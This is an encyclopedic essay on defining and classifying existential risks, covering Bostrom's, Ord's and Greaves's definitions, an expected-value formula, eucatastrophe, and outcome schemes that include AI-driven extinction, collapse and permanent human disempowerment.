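# Classifying existential risks: extinction, permanent collapse, and the place of value change in AI

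## What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Human extinction is the most obvious such catastrophe, but people might also survive in large numbers and still permanently lose nearly all of that potential.

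During the Cold War, philosophers and scientists discussed the end of humanity mostly as a question about nuclear weapons, and they discussed it less after the war ended. The term "existential risk" in its present sense dates from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge later took up the subject.

### The standard definitions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called a risk existential if a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defined it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of such life or a "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's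 longterm potential" and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction.

The word "premature", added in 2013, accounts for the fact that humanity will end at some point whatever anyone does. For Bostrom, extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation could presumably send self-replicating probes to other stars, redesign human biology and build artificial minds. It need not do any of these things, as long as it could quickly develop the means. If such a civilisation flourished for billions of years and died when the universe ran out of usable energy, Bostrom would count that as a success. On a strict reading of the 2002 wording, it would count as annihilation.

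The word "permanent" excludes disasters from which humanity recovers, however terrible. The EA Forum entry *Existential catastrophe* therefore counts a collapse of civilisation only if it is global and irreversible. Ord also includes a collapse that leaves a remote chance of recovery.

The word "drastic" sets a high threshold for how much of humanity's potential must be lost, but not an exact one. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of that potential be gone and very little remain. The research group Convergence Analysis suggested adding "the vast majority" to Ord's definition, because "destruction" alone could suggest that nothing survives. On any of these readings, permanently losing a tenth of what humanity could have achieved would be a colossal loss but not an existential catastrophe.

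"Potential" is the hardest part of the definition to pin down. It refers roughly to the futures that humanity could still reach, so losing options can be a catastrophe even without visible destruction. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. Nobody suffers on the day of the decision, but the damage to the child's life may be severe and lasting. Similarly, an irrevocable decision to give up all further technological progress could be an existential catastrophe even if life stayed about as pleasant as it is now. Bostrom's phrase "for desirable future development" adds the requirement that the lost futures would have been good, so the definition depends on a value judgement. Philosophers still disagree about how to make the definition precise. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several rival versions, some of which replace potential with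 expected value.

Ord describes the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or the distribution of power become effectively permanent. It isn't necessarily bad (an irreversible ban on slavery would count), but it explains how a catastrophe could last for ever without killing anyone.

Bostrom and Ord also use "humanity" in a broad sense. For Bostrom it means Earth-originating intelligent life, where intelligence requires a capacity for language, science, technology and cumulative culture. If people altered themselves until they no longer belonged to the species *Homo sapiens*, that would not necessarily be a catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that permanently preventing all such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord's reason for the broad sense is moral. Humans are the only beings known to respond to moral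 argument, and if they give rise to others who do, the word should cover those too. These might include artificial minds, so whether a future in which machines have replaced people is a catastrophe depends on what the machines are like and what they do.

The two versions differ in odd cases. If humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, Bostrom's phrase would seem to include that species, although humans would have played no part in its origin. For this reason, Convergence Analysis preferred to speak of humanity "or its descendants" in *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

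### Scope and severity

Bostrom separates existential risks from lesser ones with a grid. One axis is scope, the range of people whom a disaster affects. In the 2013 version it starts with a single person and runs past everyone now alive to "trans-generational" disasters, which affect many generations, and "pan-generational" ones, which affect all or almost all generations to come. The other axis is severity. An endurable harm is serious but doesn't completely ruin people's lives, while a crushing one kills them or permanently and drastically lowers their quality of life. Filled in with Bostrom's examples, the grid looks like this:

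| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | Loss of one Picasso painting | Loss of cultural heritage | Existential risks |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one beetle species | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming by a hundredth of a degree | Thinner ozone layer | Short-lived world tyranny |
| Local | One more car in traffic | Recession in one country | Genocide |
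| Personal | Loss of a hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

A recession in one country is local and endurable. A worldwide recession is global but still endurable, because economies recover. A dark age might stifle thought worldwide for centuries, and it would still count as endurable if it ended.

Whether a world tyranny counts as an existential risk depends on how long it lasts. A brief one is crushing for the people who live under it but leaves later generations free, while a permanent one belongs in the top right-hand corner with extinction, even if the population never falls. Bostrom thinks a regime might be able to use ubiquitous surveillance and chemical manipulation of the brain to make its overthrow impossible.

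The 2002 grid's scopes stopped at "global", with no rows for future generations. Its severities were "endurable" and "terminal", so severity had to cover whether humanity could recover. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an endurable global risk because humanity could eventually recover from it, horrible as it would be. The later grid wouldn't class the same regime as an existential risk either, because it would count as crushing but wouldn't last long enough.

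Neither diagram shows probability, which Bostrom treats as a third dimension. A very unlikely risk can therefore still be existential, because the grid classifies what is at stake, not how much attention a risk deserves.

### Why the loss of the future comes first

The best-known argument for giving the top row of the grid so much weight is older than the term "existential risk". In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone will rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between the first and second outcomes is greater than the difference between the second and third.

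Parfit expected most people to think that the step from peace to a war that kills 99 per cent of people is worse than the step from that war to one that kills everyone. Counting only deaths, this is right, because with today's population of roughly eight billion, the first step kills about 7.9 billion people and the second about 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless held that the second step is very much worse. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. Survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild and continue that history, but the other war would leave nobody to do so.

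A person doesn't have to be a utilitarian to accept this. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness of everyone who would have lived, but Parfit also had in mind people who care little about total happiness and a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world. The greatest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead, and extinction would prevent them.

Bostrom later estimated the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> lives, assuming that a billion people could live sustainably on Earth at any one time for a billion years, each for about a century. That is more than a million times the number of people alive today, and it excludes any settlement of space. The estimate matters morally only under certain assumptions, chiefly that lives in the far future count as much as present ones and that it is good for additional happy people to exist.

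Parfit's comparison also depends on the survivors of the 99 per cent war recovering. If they never rebuilt, that war would be an existential catastrophe too, and the difference in badness between it and extinction would be much smaller. The comparison is between losing the future and keeping it, and extinction is only the clearest example of losing it.

Parfit was right about what most people would say. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the comparison to members of the British public, with 80 per cent dying in the middle outcome. Among those who ranked the three outcomes as Parfit did, only 23 per cent thought the second step was the bigger one. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they described a very long and happy future for any humanity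 that survived. The figures were lower in an American sample but followed the same order. The low first figure seems to come largely from people focusing on the victims and not thinking about the future, rather than from judging the future unimportant. Still, half of those asked to consider the long-term consequences did not think the second step was bigger.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from more recent surveys. Between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in the United States and China thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. But when Americans ranked eight social issues by importance, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

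### Risks, catastrophes and causes

Writers often use "existential risk" to mean the catastrophe itself, which causes confusion. Convergence Analysis cites a paper on pandemics that gives each pandemic of a certain kind a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this is the chance that a pandemic creates some danger of extinction. The paper's authors almost certainly meant the chance that it causes extinction, a far more alarming outcome.

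A risk can exist even if the catastrophe turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because risk depends on the evidence people have when they decide.

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, which can come long before anyone feels the effects. If greenhouse gas emissions in this century made a later collapse unavoidable, the existential catastrophe would have happened in this century, even if the collapse came several centuries later. Some existential catastrophes might happen without anyone recognising them as such.

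"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term for anything that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide. Every existential risk is a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes would not be existential.

One can sort existential catastrophes by outcome, meaning how the future ends up, or by cause, meaning what brings the catastrophe about. In *The Precipice*, Ord sorts them by the outcome the world gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in some terrible form. A list of asteroids, pathogens and nuclear weapons sorts them by cause.

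Nuclear war is a cause that could lead to different outcomes. It might kill everyone, directly or through its effects on the climate, which would be extinction. It might leave scattered survivors whose descendants never rebuild, which would be unrecovered collapse. Or the survivors might recover after a few centuries, in which case there would have been no existential catastrophe. In 2002, Bostrom listed nuclear holocaust under sudden extinction, but acknowledged in the same passage that some people might survive into a ruined civilisation. Different causes can also lead to the same outcome. For example, an asteroid or an engineered virus could cause extinction, as a war could. Adding the probability of nuclear catastrophe to the probability of extinction would double-count the futures in which nuclear war causes extinction.

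## Testing the definition: value, potential and permanence

The standard definitions agree about extinction, but it is unclear whether they cover a dictatorship that might one day fall, or a disaster that is enormous but brief. Greaves uses cases like these to test four definitions of existential catastrophe: extinction, loss of actual value, loss of expected value, and loss of potential. Greaves prefers the expected value definition, with the condition that the loss be permanent, but doesn't claim that the arguments are conclusive.

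### Extinction and actual value

The simplest option is to count only extinction. Greaves's best version of this is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Greaves adds "sentient" to Bostrom's wording because humans seem special in both their intelligence and their unusually high capacity for well-being, and a successor that lacked the second might be no replacement. But Greaves thinks even this kind of extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if machines without feelings replace humanity and then create large numbers of happy beings of some other kind.

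An extinction-only definition leaves out too much. It omits unrecovered collapse, permanent tyranny, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people at any one time, even if humanity lasts just as long as it otherwise would have. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, also raise a problem about timing. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and nobody survives. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. But the takeover had already done most of the damage, because from then on humanity would only remain under the regime until something wiped it out.

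A broader approach defines an existential catastrophe directly by the loss, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value against a baseline in which humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. Happy aliens whom humans never meet would exist in either case, so they don't affect the result. Without the baseline, human extinction might look like a small loss in a universe full of such aliens.

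"Value" here means the value that the future turns out to have, so nobody can be sure at the time whether an event is an existential catastrophe. If a dictatorship looks permanent but falls after fifty years, its rise was not one. Trivial acts can also qualify. Helping someone across a road slightly alters the timing of later events and affects which children people conceive. If this led to a permanent tyranny a century later, helping the pedestrian would have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves calls this "arguably a little strange" but sees no practical harm in it. It gives nobody a reason to stop helping pedestrians, because refusing to help is just as likely to end badly.

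One could exclude the pedestrian by counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami. But this would also exclude most of the events the term is meant for, because most of the loss in an existential catastrophe comes later, in centuries that go badly or never happen. One could instead require that the loss be reasonably predictable, but Greaves thinks that anyone who adds this requirement might more naturally use expected value.

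### The expected-value formula

Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed calling an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of expected value. Greaves adds the extinction baseline and writes the condition as an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>C</sub>] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>X</sub>])

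where:

- V gives the value of each possible future.
- p is the set of probabilities that a particular person's evidence supports at a particular time.
- E[V, p] is the expected value of the future on those probabilities. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability and adds up the results.
- p<sub>C</sub> is what p becomes on the supposition that C happens.
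- X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and p<sub>X</sub> is what p becomes on the supposition that X happens.
- α is the threshold, a large fraction below 1.

The left-hand side is the expected value that C destroys. The bracket on the right is the expected value of humanity's future, relative to immediate extinction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, which she considers appropriate because the concept itself is vague. A permanent loss of 5 per cent is well below either figure, though *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that avoiding such a loss can matter more than removing a small risk of extinction.

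Greaves tests the definition on a dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it. Let immediate extinction be worth 0, and let the expected value of the future before the takeover be 100. Suppose the regime is worth nothing and that escaping from it would restore everything. After the takeover, the expected value is

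0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

so the takeover has destroyed 99 per cent of the expected value, which is above either threshold. Yet the best possible future is exactly as good as it was before, because humanity might still escape and go on to reach it.

The verdict can depend on the threshold, α. If life under the regime were bearable, so that a future under it was worth 20, the expected value after the takeover would be 20.8, a loss of about 79 per cent. That loss would count if α were 50 per cent but not if it were 90 per cent. If the regime were so cruel that a future under it was worth −50, the expected value would fall to −48.5, and the takeover would be worse than extinction.

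Cotton-Barratt and Ord use almost the same case against Bostrom's definition, which doesn't clearly settle whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe. Saying it isn't one seems wrong, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent any other. But saying it is one is odd if humanity later escapes, since the loss of potential then wasn't permanent. They trace the problem to the fact that potential "isn't binary". The takeover greatly reduces potential without eliminating it, and a measure of expected value can reflect that difference.

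Their definition also allows two existential catastrophes in a row. If the regime takes over and the chance of escape later disappears, the expected value falls from 100 to 1 and then from 1 to 0. The second loss is tiny compared with the first, but it counts because it removes all the value that was left. Since the definition depends on the fraction of expected value lost, two existential catastrophes can differ enormously in absolute size.

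### Why discovering a catastrophe should not count as one

The formula compares p with what p becomes if C happens, but there is more than one way to work out the second value. Tracking how people's probabilities change over time doesn't work. Extinction would leave nobody whose probability could fall, and people living under a permanent dictatorship might always reasonably believe that freedom was close.

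Greaves illustrates the choice with a secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and expect to win within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only the dictatorship's inner circle knows this. Intuitively, the existential catastrophe happened when the regime took over, even if the public only later discovers that it is permanent.

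The usual way to update probabilities is conditioning, which means asking what one should believe after learning that the event has happened. Suppose the public's evidence gives a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent, and the future is worth 0 if it is and 100 if it isn't, so the expected value is 90. If people then learn of convincing evidence that the regime is permanent, they should become almost certain that it is, and the expected value falls to nearly 0, so by this method the discovery itself is an existential catastrophe.

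Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which means asking what would be true if the event happened, while holding fixed anything the event wouldn't cause. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent. The evidence would be accurate if the regime is permanent and misleading if it isn't, so the chance of permanence stays at 10 per cent and the expected value stays at 90, assuming that misleading evidence wouldn't discourage the resistance. Because the discovery doesn't reduce expected value, it isn't an existential catastrophe. This distinction comes from decision theory, where it matters for choices that are evidence of a good outcome without causing it.

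Whether the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe makes little practical difference. Greaves points out that even if it did, nobody would have a reason to spend resources on avoiding it. There is plausibly no way to make the bad news less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely.

The result also depends on how we describe the event. Suppose that, before the takeover, people's evidence suggests a 90 per cent chance of recovering completely from a dictatorship. Described as "a dictatorship takes over", the event destroys only about a tenth of the expected value, but described as "a dictatorship takes over permanently", it destroys nearly all of it. For a definition based on evidence, the description therefore has to include the permanence.

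The definition also has difficulty with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship had begun in 2010 and everyone had known it since, their probabilities in 2023 would already take it into account. Supposing that it happened would change nothing, so it wouldn't seem to be an existential catastrophe. One answer is that it was an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it happened. Greaves compares the difficulty to a well-known puzzle in the philosophy of science about how evidence that scientists already have can support a new theory.

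Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid some of these problems by using objective probabilities, which don't depend on what anyone knows. Greaves develops a version of this idea that uses the chances given by ordinary large-scale descriptions of the world. In this sense, a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads even if the laws of physics already determine the result. President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even could be an estimate of such a chance. An existential catastrophe would then be a large fall in expected value over time, whether or not anyone noticed. In the secret lock-in, the chance of recovery collapses when the dictatorship becomes permanent and doesn't fall further when the public finds out.

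Objective chances depend on the level of description, which is the drawback of using them to calculate expected value. If physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1 at the most basic level, so no event could change the expected value. Psychology, social science and everyday descriptions might each give different chances, and it isn't obvious which to use. Greaves leans towards evidence-based probabilities for this reason, but accepts that others could reasonably choose differently.

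### What "potential" could mean

Most authors still define existential catastrophes in terms of potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for example, defines existential AI risk by outcomes that permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future potential. Convergence Analysis note that Ord deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Kritika Maheshwari, reviewing Ord's book in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, points out that the set presumably includes futures full of genocide and war. If every possible future counted towards humanity's potential, extinction would be bad partly because it prevented these terrible futures. Maheshwari suggests counting only the good futures, or speaking explicitly of humanity's positive potential.

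Greaves considers three more precise readings. One is that humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible. This fails in the dictatorship with the escape hatch, where that value doesn't change. It may fail even for extinction, because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. For example, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity after everyone had died. Excluding such remote possibilities would mean taking probabilities into account, which expected value already does.

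On another reading, which Ord also considers, potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are worrying because people probably won't follow the best course. A permanent world dictatorship is one example. Assuming that humanity always acts for the best excludes such scenarios from the calculation.

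The remaining reading of "potential" is expected value. Greaves concludes that the two are theoretically equivalent when "potential" is properly understood, and that the official definition would be less confusing if it used "expected value" instead.

The argument is convincing for the escape hatch, but equating potential with expected value conflicts with the ordinary sense of "potential". A gifted child at a terrible school has a great deal of potential, even if she will probably never fulfil it. Expected value falls with her chance of success, so it can't separate what she could do from what she probably will do. The same applies to humanity. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a magnificent future worth 10,000, and otherwise a decent one worth 100. The expected value is about 110. If a treaty permanently rules out the magnificent future, the expected value falls to 100, a loss of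 about 9 per cent, while the value of the best possible future falls by 99 per cent. Someone who thinks of potential as what humanity could achieve at its best would call the treaty an existential catastrophe, but on Greaves's definition it isn't one.

Ord's example of irrevocably giving up technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition if humanity would otherwise probably have used that progress well, but perhaps not if the chance of that was already small.

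### What a permanence condition excludes

None of the value-based definitions requires the loss to be permanent. To show why this might matter, Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, in the twenty-first century, creates more people than are expected to live after 2200 and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

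Suppose the future after 2200 is worth 100 and the victims' suffering is worth −100, and ignore everything else. The sadist's actions reduce the expected value of the future from 100 to 0, as extinction would. They would therefore count as an existential catastrophe under the formula above, even though humanity later flourishes just as it would have without them.

Greaves's preferred definition excludes this case by requiring the "permanent loss" of a large fraction of expected value. The sadist's harm is also permanent in one sense, because nothing that happens after 2200 can undo the suffering, so the total value of history from the twenty-first century onwards stays at 0. But the value of the future counted from any date after 2200 returns to normal. For a loss to be permanent in the sense Greaves needs, a large fraction of expected value must be missing whatever date one starts counting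 from.

The condition must also depend on what the evidence leads people to expect, to fit the escape hatch. At the time of the takeover, people should expect nearly all the value of every later century to be lost, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. If the condition depended instead on whether humanity actually recovered, an unlikely escape centuries later would mean that the takeover had never been one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord found this oddity in Bostrom's definition.

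The short burst of suffering in the example is stipulated to be as bad as extinction. Greaves excludes it because no realistic scenario looks like this, and a narrower definition focuses attention on the cases that people are actually worried about. As a result, the definition no longer covers everything as bad as extinction.

The condition may also exclude some cases of human extinction. In a commentary on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo (2024) argues that the loss might be only temporary if another intelligent, sentient species later evolved. He estimates that after an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, there is about a 0.05 per cent chance that no such species would evolve in the billion years the Earth remains habitable. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average, twice the time since that impact. The estimate is very weak evidence, because it treats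 a single case in which intelligence did evolve as typical. But the conceptual point doesn't depend on it, because definitions in terms of Earth-originating life would cover such a species.

### Existential eucatastrophe

Because expected value can rise as well as fall, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define the opposite of an existential catastrophe. An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which there is much more expected value than before. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope", by analogy with existential risk. The word "eucatastrophe" comes from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

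Their main historical example is the origin of life. If life was unlikely to arise on Earth, the expected value of the planet's future may have jumped when life appeared. The same goes for intelligence, and for passing any "great filter", an improbable step on the way to an advanced civilisation. Escaping from a nearly permanent dictatorship would be another example. In the case above, escape would raise the expected value from 1 back to 100, so humanity would have had an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe.

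Cotton-Barratt and Ord think some people already work to increase existential hope by preparing humanity for whatever obstacles come. Greaves doubts that this is separate from reducing existential risk, because good preparation could equally prevent catastrophes. A single action often does both. Suppose humanity has an even chance of developing some technology safely, and that the future will be worth 200 if it does and 10 if it doesn't, on a scale where extinction is worth 0. The expected value is 105. Success would raise it by 95, or about 90 per cent, and failure would lower it by the same amount. Making success more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

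When one result is already very likely, success and failure change the expected value by very different amounts. If the chance of success were 99 per cent, the expected value would be about 198. Failure would be an existential catastrophe because it would destroy 95 per cent of that value, while success would add only 1 per cent.

Some failures aren't events. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but never settling space would not. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the best it could achieve, so missing a eucatastrophe would itself be a catastrophe. They find it more natural to think in terms of events. If life never appears on a suitable planet, they would call this a missed eucatastrophe, not an existential catastrophe lasting billions of years.

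### If extinction would not be very bad

Greaves's formula uses extinction as its measure of badness, so it depends on the view that extinction would be very bad, which some philosophers reject. The view follows easily from totalism, the theory that the value of an outcome is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. The implications of person-affecting theories are less clear. On these theories, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people whom extinction prevents from existing are never there to be worse off. Philosophers who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness may not think that extinction would be bad overall, because it would also prevent future suffering. Others think that humans do so much harm to animals that their early extinction would be an improvement. Parfit's points about science, art and justice, however, don't depend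 on totalism.

Maheshwari describes James Lenman's doubt that humanity's early end would be like a person's premature death. Whether the present is humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how much longer humanity lasts. Maheshwari imagines Ord replying that humanity is young because it has barely begun to achieve its goal of reaching its full potential. But then it is hard to say when humanity would have fulfilled that potential, or how anyone would know that it hadn't already.

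The formula gives absurd results for someone who thinks humanity's future is worth less than extinction. Suppose the future is worth 10 less than immediate extinction and α is 50 per cent, so the right-hand side is −5. An event that makes no difference destroys 0 value, which is more than −5, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. If the future is only slightly better than extinction, trivial losses also count as existential catastrophes. The formula works as intended only if humanity's future is worth far more than extinction.

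People who doubt that extinction would be an existential catastrophe can still use the broader concept. They may well agree that a permanent totalitarian regime would be one, but they need a different benchmark for how bad such a catastrophe has to be. Greaves leaves this open because the right benchmark depends on why someone thinks extinction wouldn't be so bad. Someone whose reason is the harm humans do to animals, for example, could measure losses against the value of human lives alone. A dictatorship that ruined nearly all future human lives would then qualify, whatever its effect on animals.

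## The main schemes that sort by outcome

The death of everyone and a permanent dictatorship can both be existential catastrophes, but they leave very different worlds. Bostrom published two schemes that sort existential catastrophes by how the future ends up, in 2002 and 2013. Ord published another in 2020, and a paper from October 2026 divides catastrophes involving AI in a similar way. The four schemes classify typical cases in mostly the same way, but they differ on catastrophes that are slow, strike a very advanced civilisation, or leave people alive and fairly comfortable.

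### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom used four categories:

- Bangs: Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, either through an accident or through a deliberate act of destruction.
- Crunches: human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses its potential to develop into posthumanity.
- Shrieks: humanity does become posthuman, but what it achieves is only a narrow band of the good futures that were open to it.
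- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably evolves until the things we value disappear, or survive only to a tiny degree of what was possible.

"Posthumanity" means a society of technologically enhanced beings with much stronger minds and bodies and much longer lives. The terminology draws partly on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men*, in which the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang.

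A nuclear war that killed everyone would be a bang. If some people survived but their descendants never regained modern technology, it would be a crunch. A posthuman world that reflected only the wishes of one selfish ruler would be a shriek. Bostrom's main example of a whimper is a posthuman civilisation in which evolution slowly wears away its core values. He thought crunches much less probable than bangs, and gave shrieks a substantial probability.

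Three of the four definitions mention posthumanity. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes the first wave of research on existential risk as explicitly transhumanist, meaning roughly that it favoured using technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. The 2002 categories fit this description well. A future in which people lived happily on Earth for a billion years but could never become posthuman would count as a crunch, as would one in which a few tribes lived among ruins.

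### The 2013 scheme as a series of questions

In 2013, Bostrom replaced posthumanity with technological maturity, which depends on what a civilisation can do and not on what kind of beings live in it. His four new classes are human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. One can find the right class for a given future by asking these questions:

1. Does humanity ever reach technological maturity? If not, go to question 2. If so, go to question 3.
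2. Does humanity survive? If not, the outcome is human extinction. If so, it is permanent stagnation.
3. Does humanity start its mature period with good prospects? If it has irreparably wasted most of the possible value, the outcome is flawed realisation. Otherwise, go to question 4.
4. Do the good prospects last? If humanity later loses them for good, the outcome is subsequent ruination. If they last, there has been no existential catastrophe.

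Permanent stagnation has three subclasses. In unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. Recurrent collapse is an endless cycle of collapse and recovery.

Flawed realisation has two subclasses. In unconsummated realisation, humanity develops mature technology but never uses it to bring about much of value. In ephemeral realisation, humanity uses the technology well at first, but the way it reached maturity means that this good state will inevitably decay.

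The change from posthumanity to maturity reclassifies some futures. If people had greatly improved minds and lived for a thousand years, but their technology stalled far below what is physically possible, they would have attained posthumanity. Their future couldn't be a crunch under the 2002 scheme, but it would be permanent stagnation under the 2013 one. If a civilisation had the best technology possible but irrevocably banned any enhancement of human beings, its future would be a crunch under the 2002 wording, whereas under the 2013 wording it would have reached maturity, and whether there had been a catastrophe would depend on how good its future was.

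The line between ephemeral realisation and subsequent ruination is particularly hard to apply because a historian might see no difference between the two. Suppose two mature civilisations each flourish for a million years and then destroy themselves in a war. The first is a case of ephemeral realisation if the way humanity reached maturity had already made the war unavoidable. The second is a case of subsequent ruination if the war was a blunder that people could have avoided right up to the end.

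### Ord's three outcomes and the AI version

Ord's scheme sorts catastrophes by what gets locked in, without reference to technological maturity. Its three classes are extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In *The precipice*, Ord describes the last as a world where civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He groups collapse and dystopia as "failed continuation".

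According to the EA Forum entry on dystopias, Ord also divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. A dystopia is undesired if nobody wants it, enforced if some people do, and desired if most or all do. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, uses much the same three-way division but describes the dystopian scenarios as more esoteric than the others.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes three outcomes, which it calls endpoints. Human extinction means no members of *Homo sapiens* remain. Irreversible civilisational collapse means humans may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent human disempowerment means humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it.

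People could be numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered. To have meaningful influence, they need institutions through which they can change the aims of AI systems, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, but they don't need to supervise every machine. They can hand decisions to machines without being disempowered as long as they can take those decisions back.

The paper treats survival, civilisational capacity and human influence as separate aspects of a future rather than points on a single scale of damage. For example, a disaster could kill billions of people but leave the survivors with a good chance of rebuilding, while disempowerment could become permanent without killing anyone.

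### Where the schemes match and where they don't

The table gives the nearest equivalents of each 2013 class in the other three schemes.

| Bostrom 2013 | Bostrom 2002 | Ord 2020 | AI paper 2026 | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Bang | Extinction | Human extinction | A bang must be sudden, and it can also happen after maturity. The 2026 endpoint covers only *Homo sapiens*. |
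| Stagnation: unrecovered collapse | Crunch | Unrecoverable collapse | Irreversible collapse | Ord allows a remote chance of recovery. |
| Stagnation: plateauing | Crunch | Unrecoverable dystopia | Disempowerment, or none | Life on a plateau could be pleasant, and people might have chosen it. |
| Stagnation: recurrent collapse | Crunch | No clear match | No clear match | Civilisation keeps coming back. |
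| Flawed realisation: unconsummated | Shriek | Unrecoverable dystopia | Disempowerment, extinction, or none | A shriek requires posthumanity. People can also waste the future while staying in control. |
| Flawed realisation: ephemeral | Usually whimper | Depends on how the decline ends | Depends on how the decline ends | A whimper must be gradual. |
| Subsequent ruination | Whimper or bang | Any of the three | Any of the three | Some sudden losses are neither whimpers nor bangs. |

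The 2002 scheme has a gap because it requires a bang to be sudden. A gradual loss of fertility could drive humanity extinct before anyone became posthuman, but this would be neither a sudden disaster nor a future in which human life continues. Bostrom may not have meant the requirement strictly. He left a gradual loss of fertility off his list of bangs because it seemed too unlikely, not because it would be too slow.

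Ord's "dystopia" covers futures that both of Bostrom's schemes separate. A stable world government that permanently bans technological progress would be a crunch in Bostrom's 2002 scheme and a plateau in his 2013 scheme. A tyranny with mature technology would be a shriek in the first and a flawed realisation in the second. Ord would class both as unrecoverable dystopia, because civilisation survives but is locked into a bad form.

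The biggest disagreement about how to label the same outcome concerns successors to humanity. One of Ord's examples of a desired dystopia, quoted by Convergence Analysis, is a world where people deliberately replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling, without realising that the machines are much less valuable. This is extinction by the 2026 paper's definition, because no humans are left. In Bostrom's 2013 scheme, it is a flawed realisation if the machines count as humanity in the broad sense and go on to reach maturity, but extinction if they don't count as humanity.

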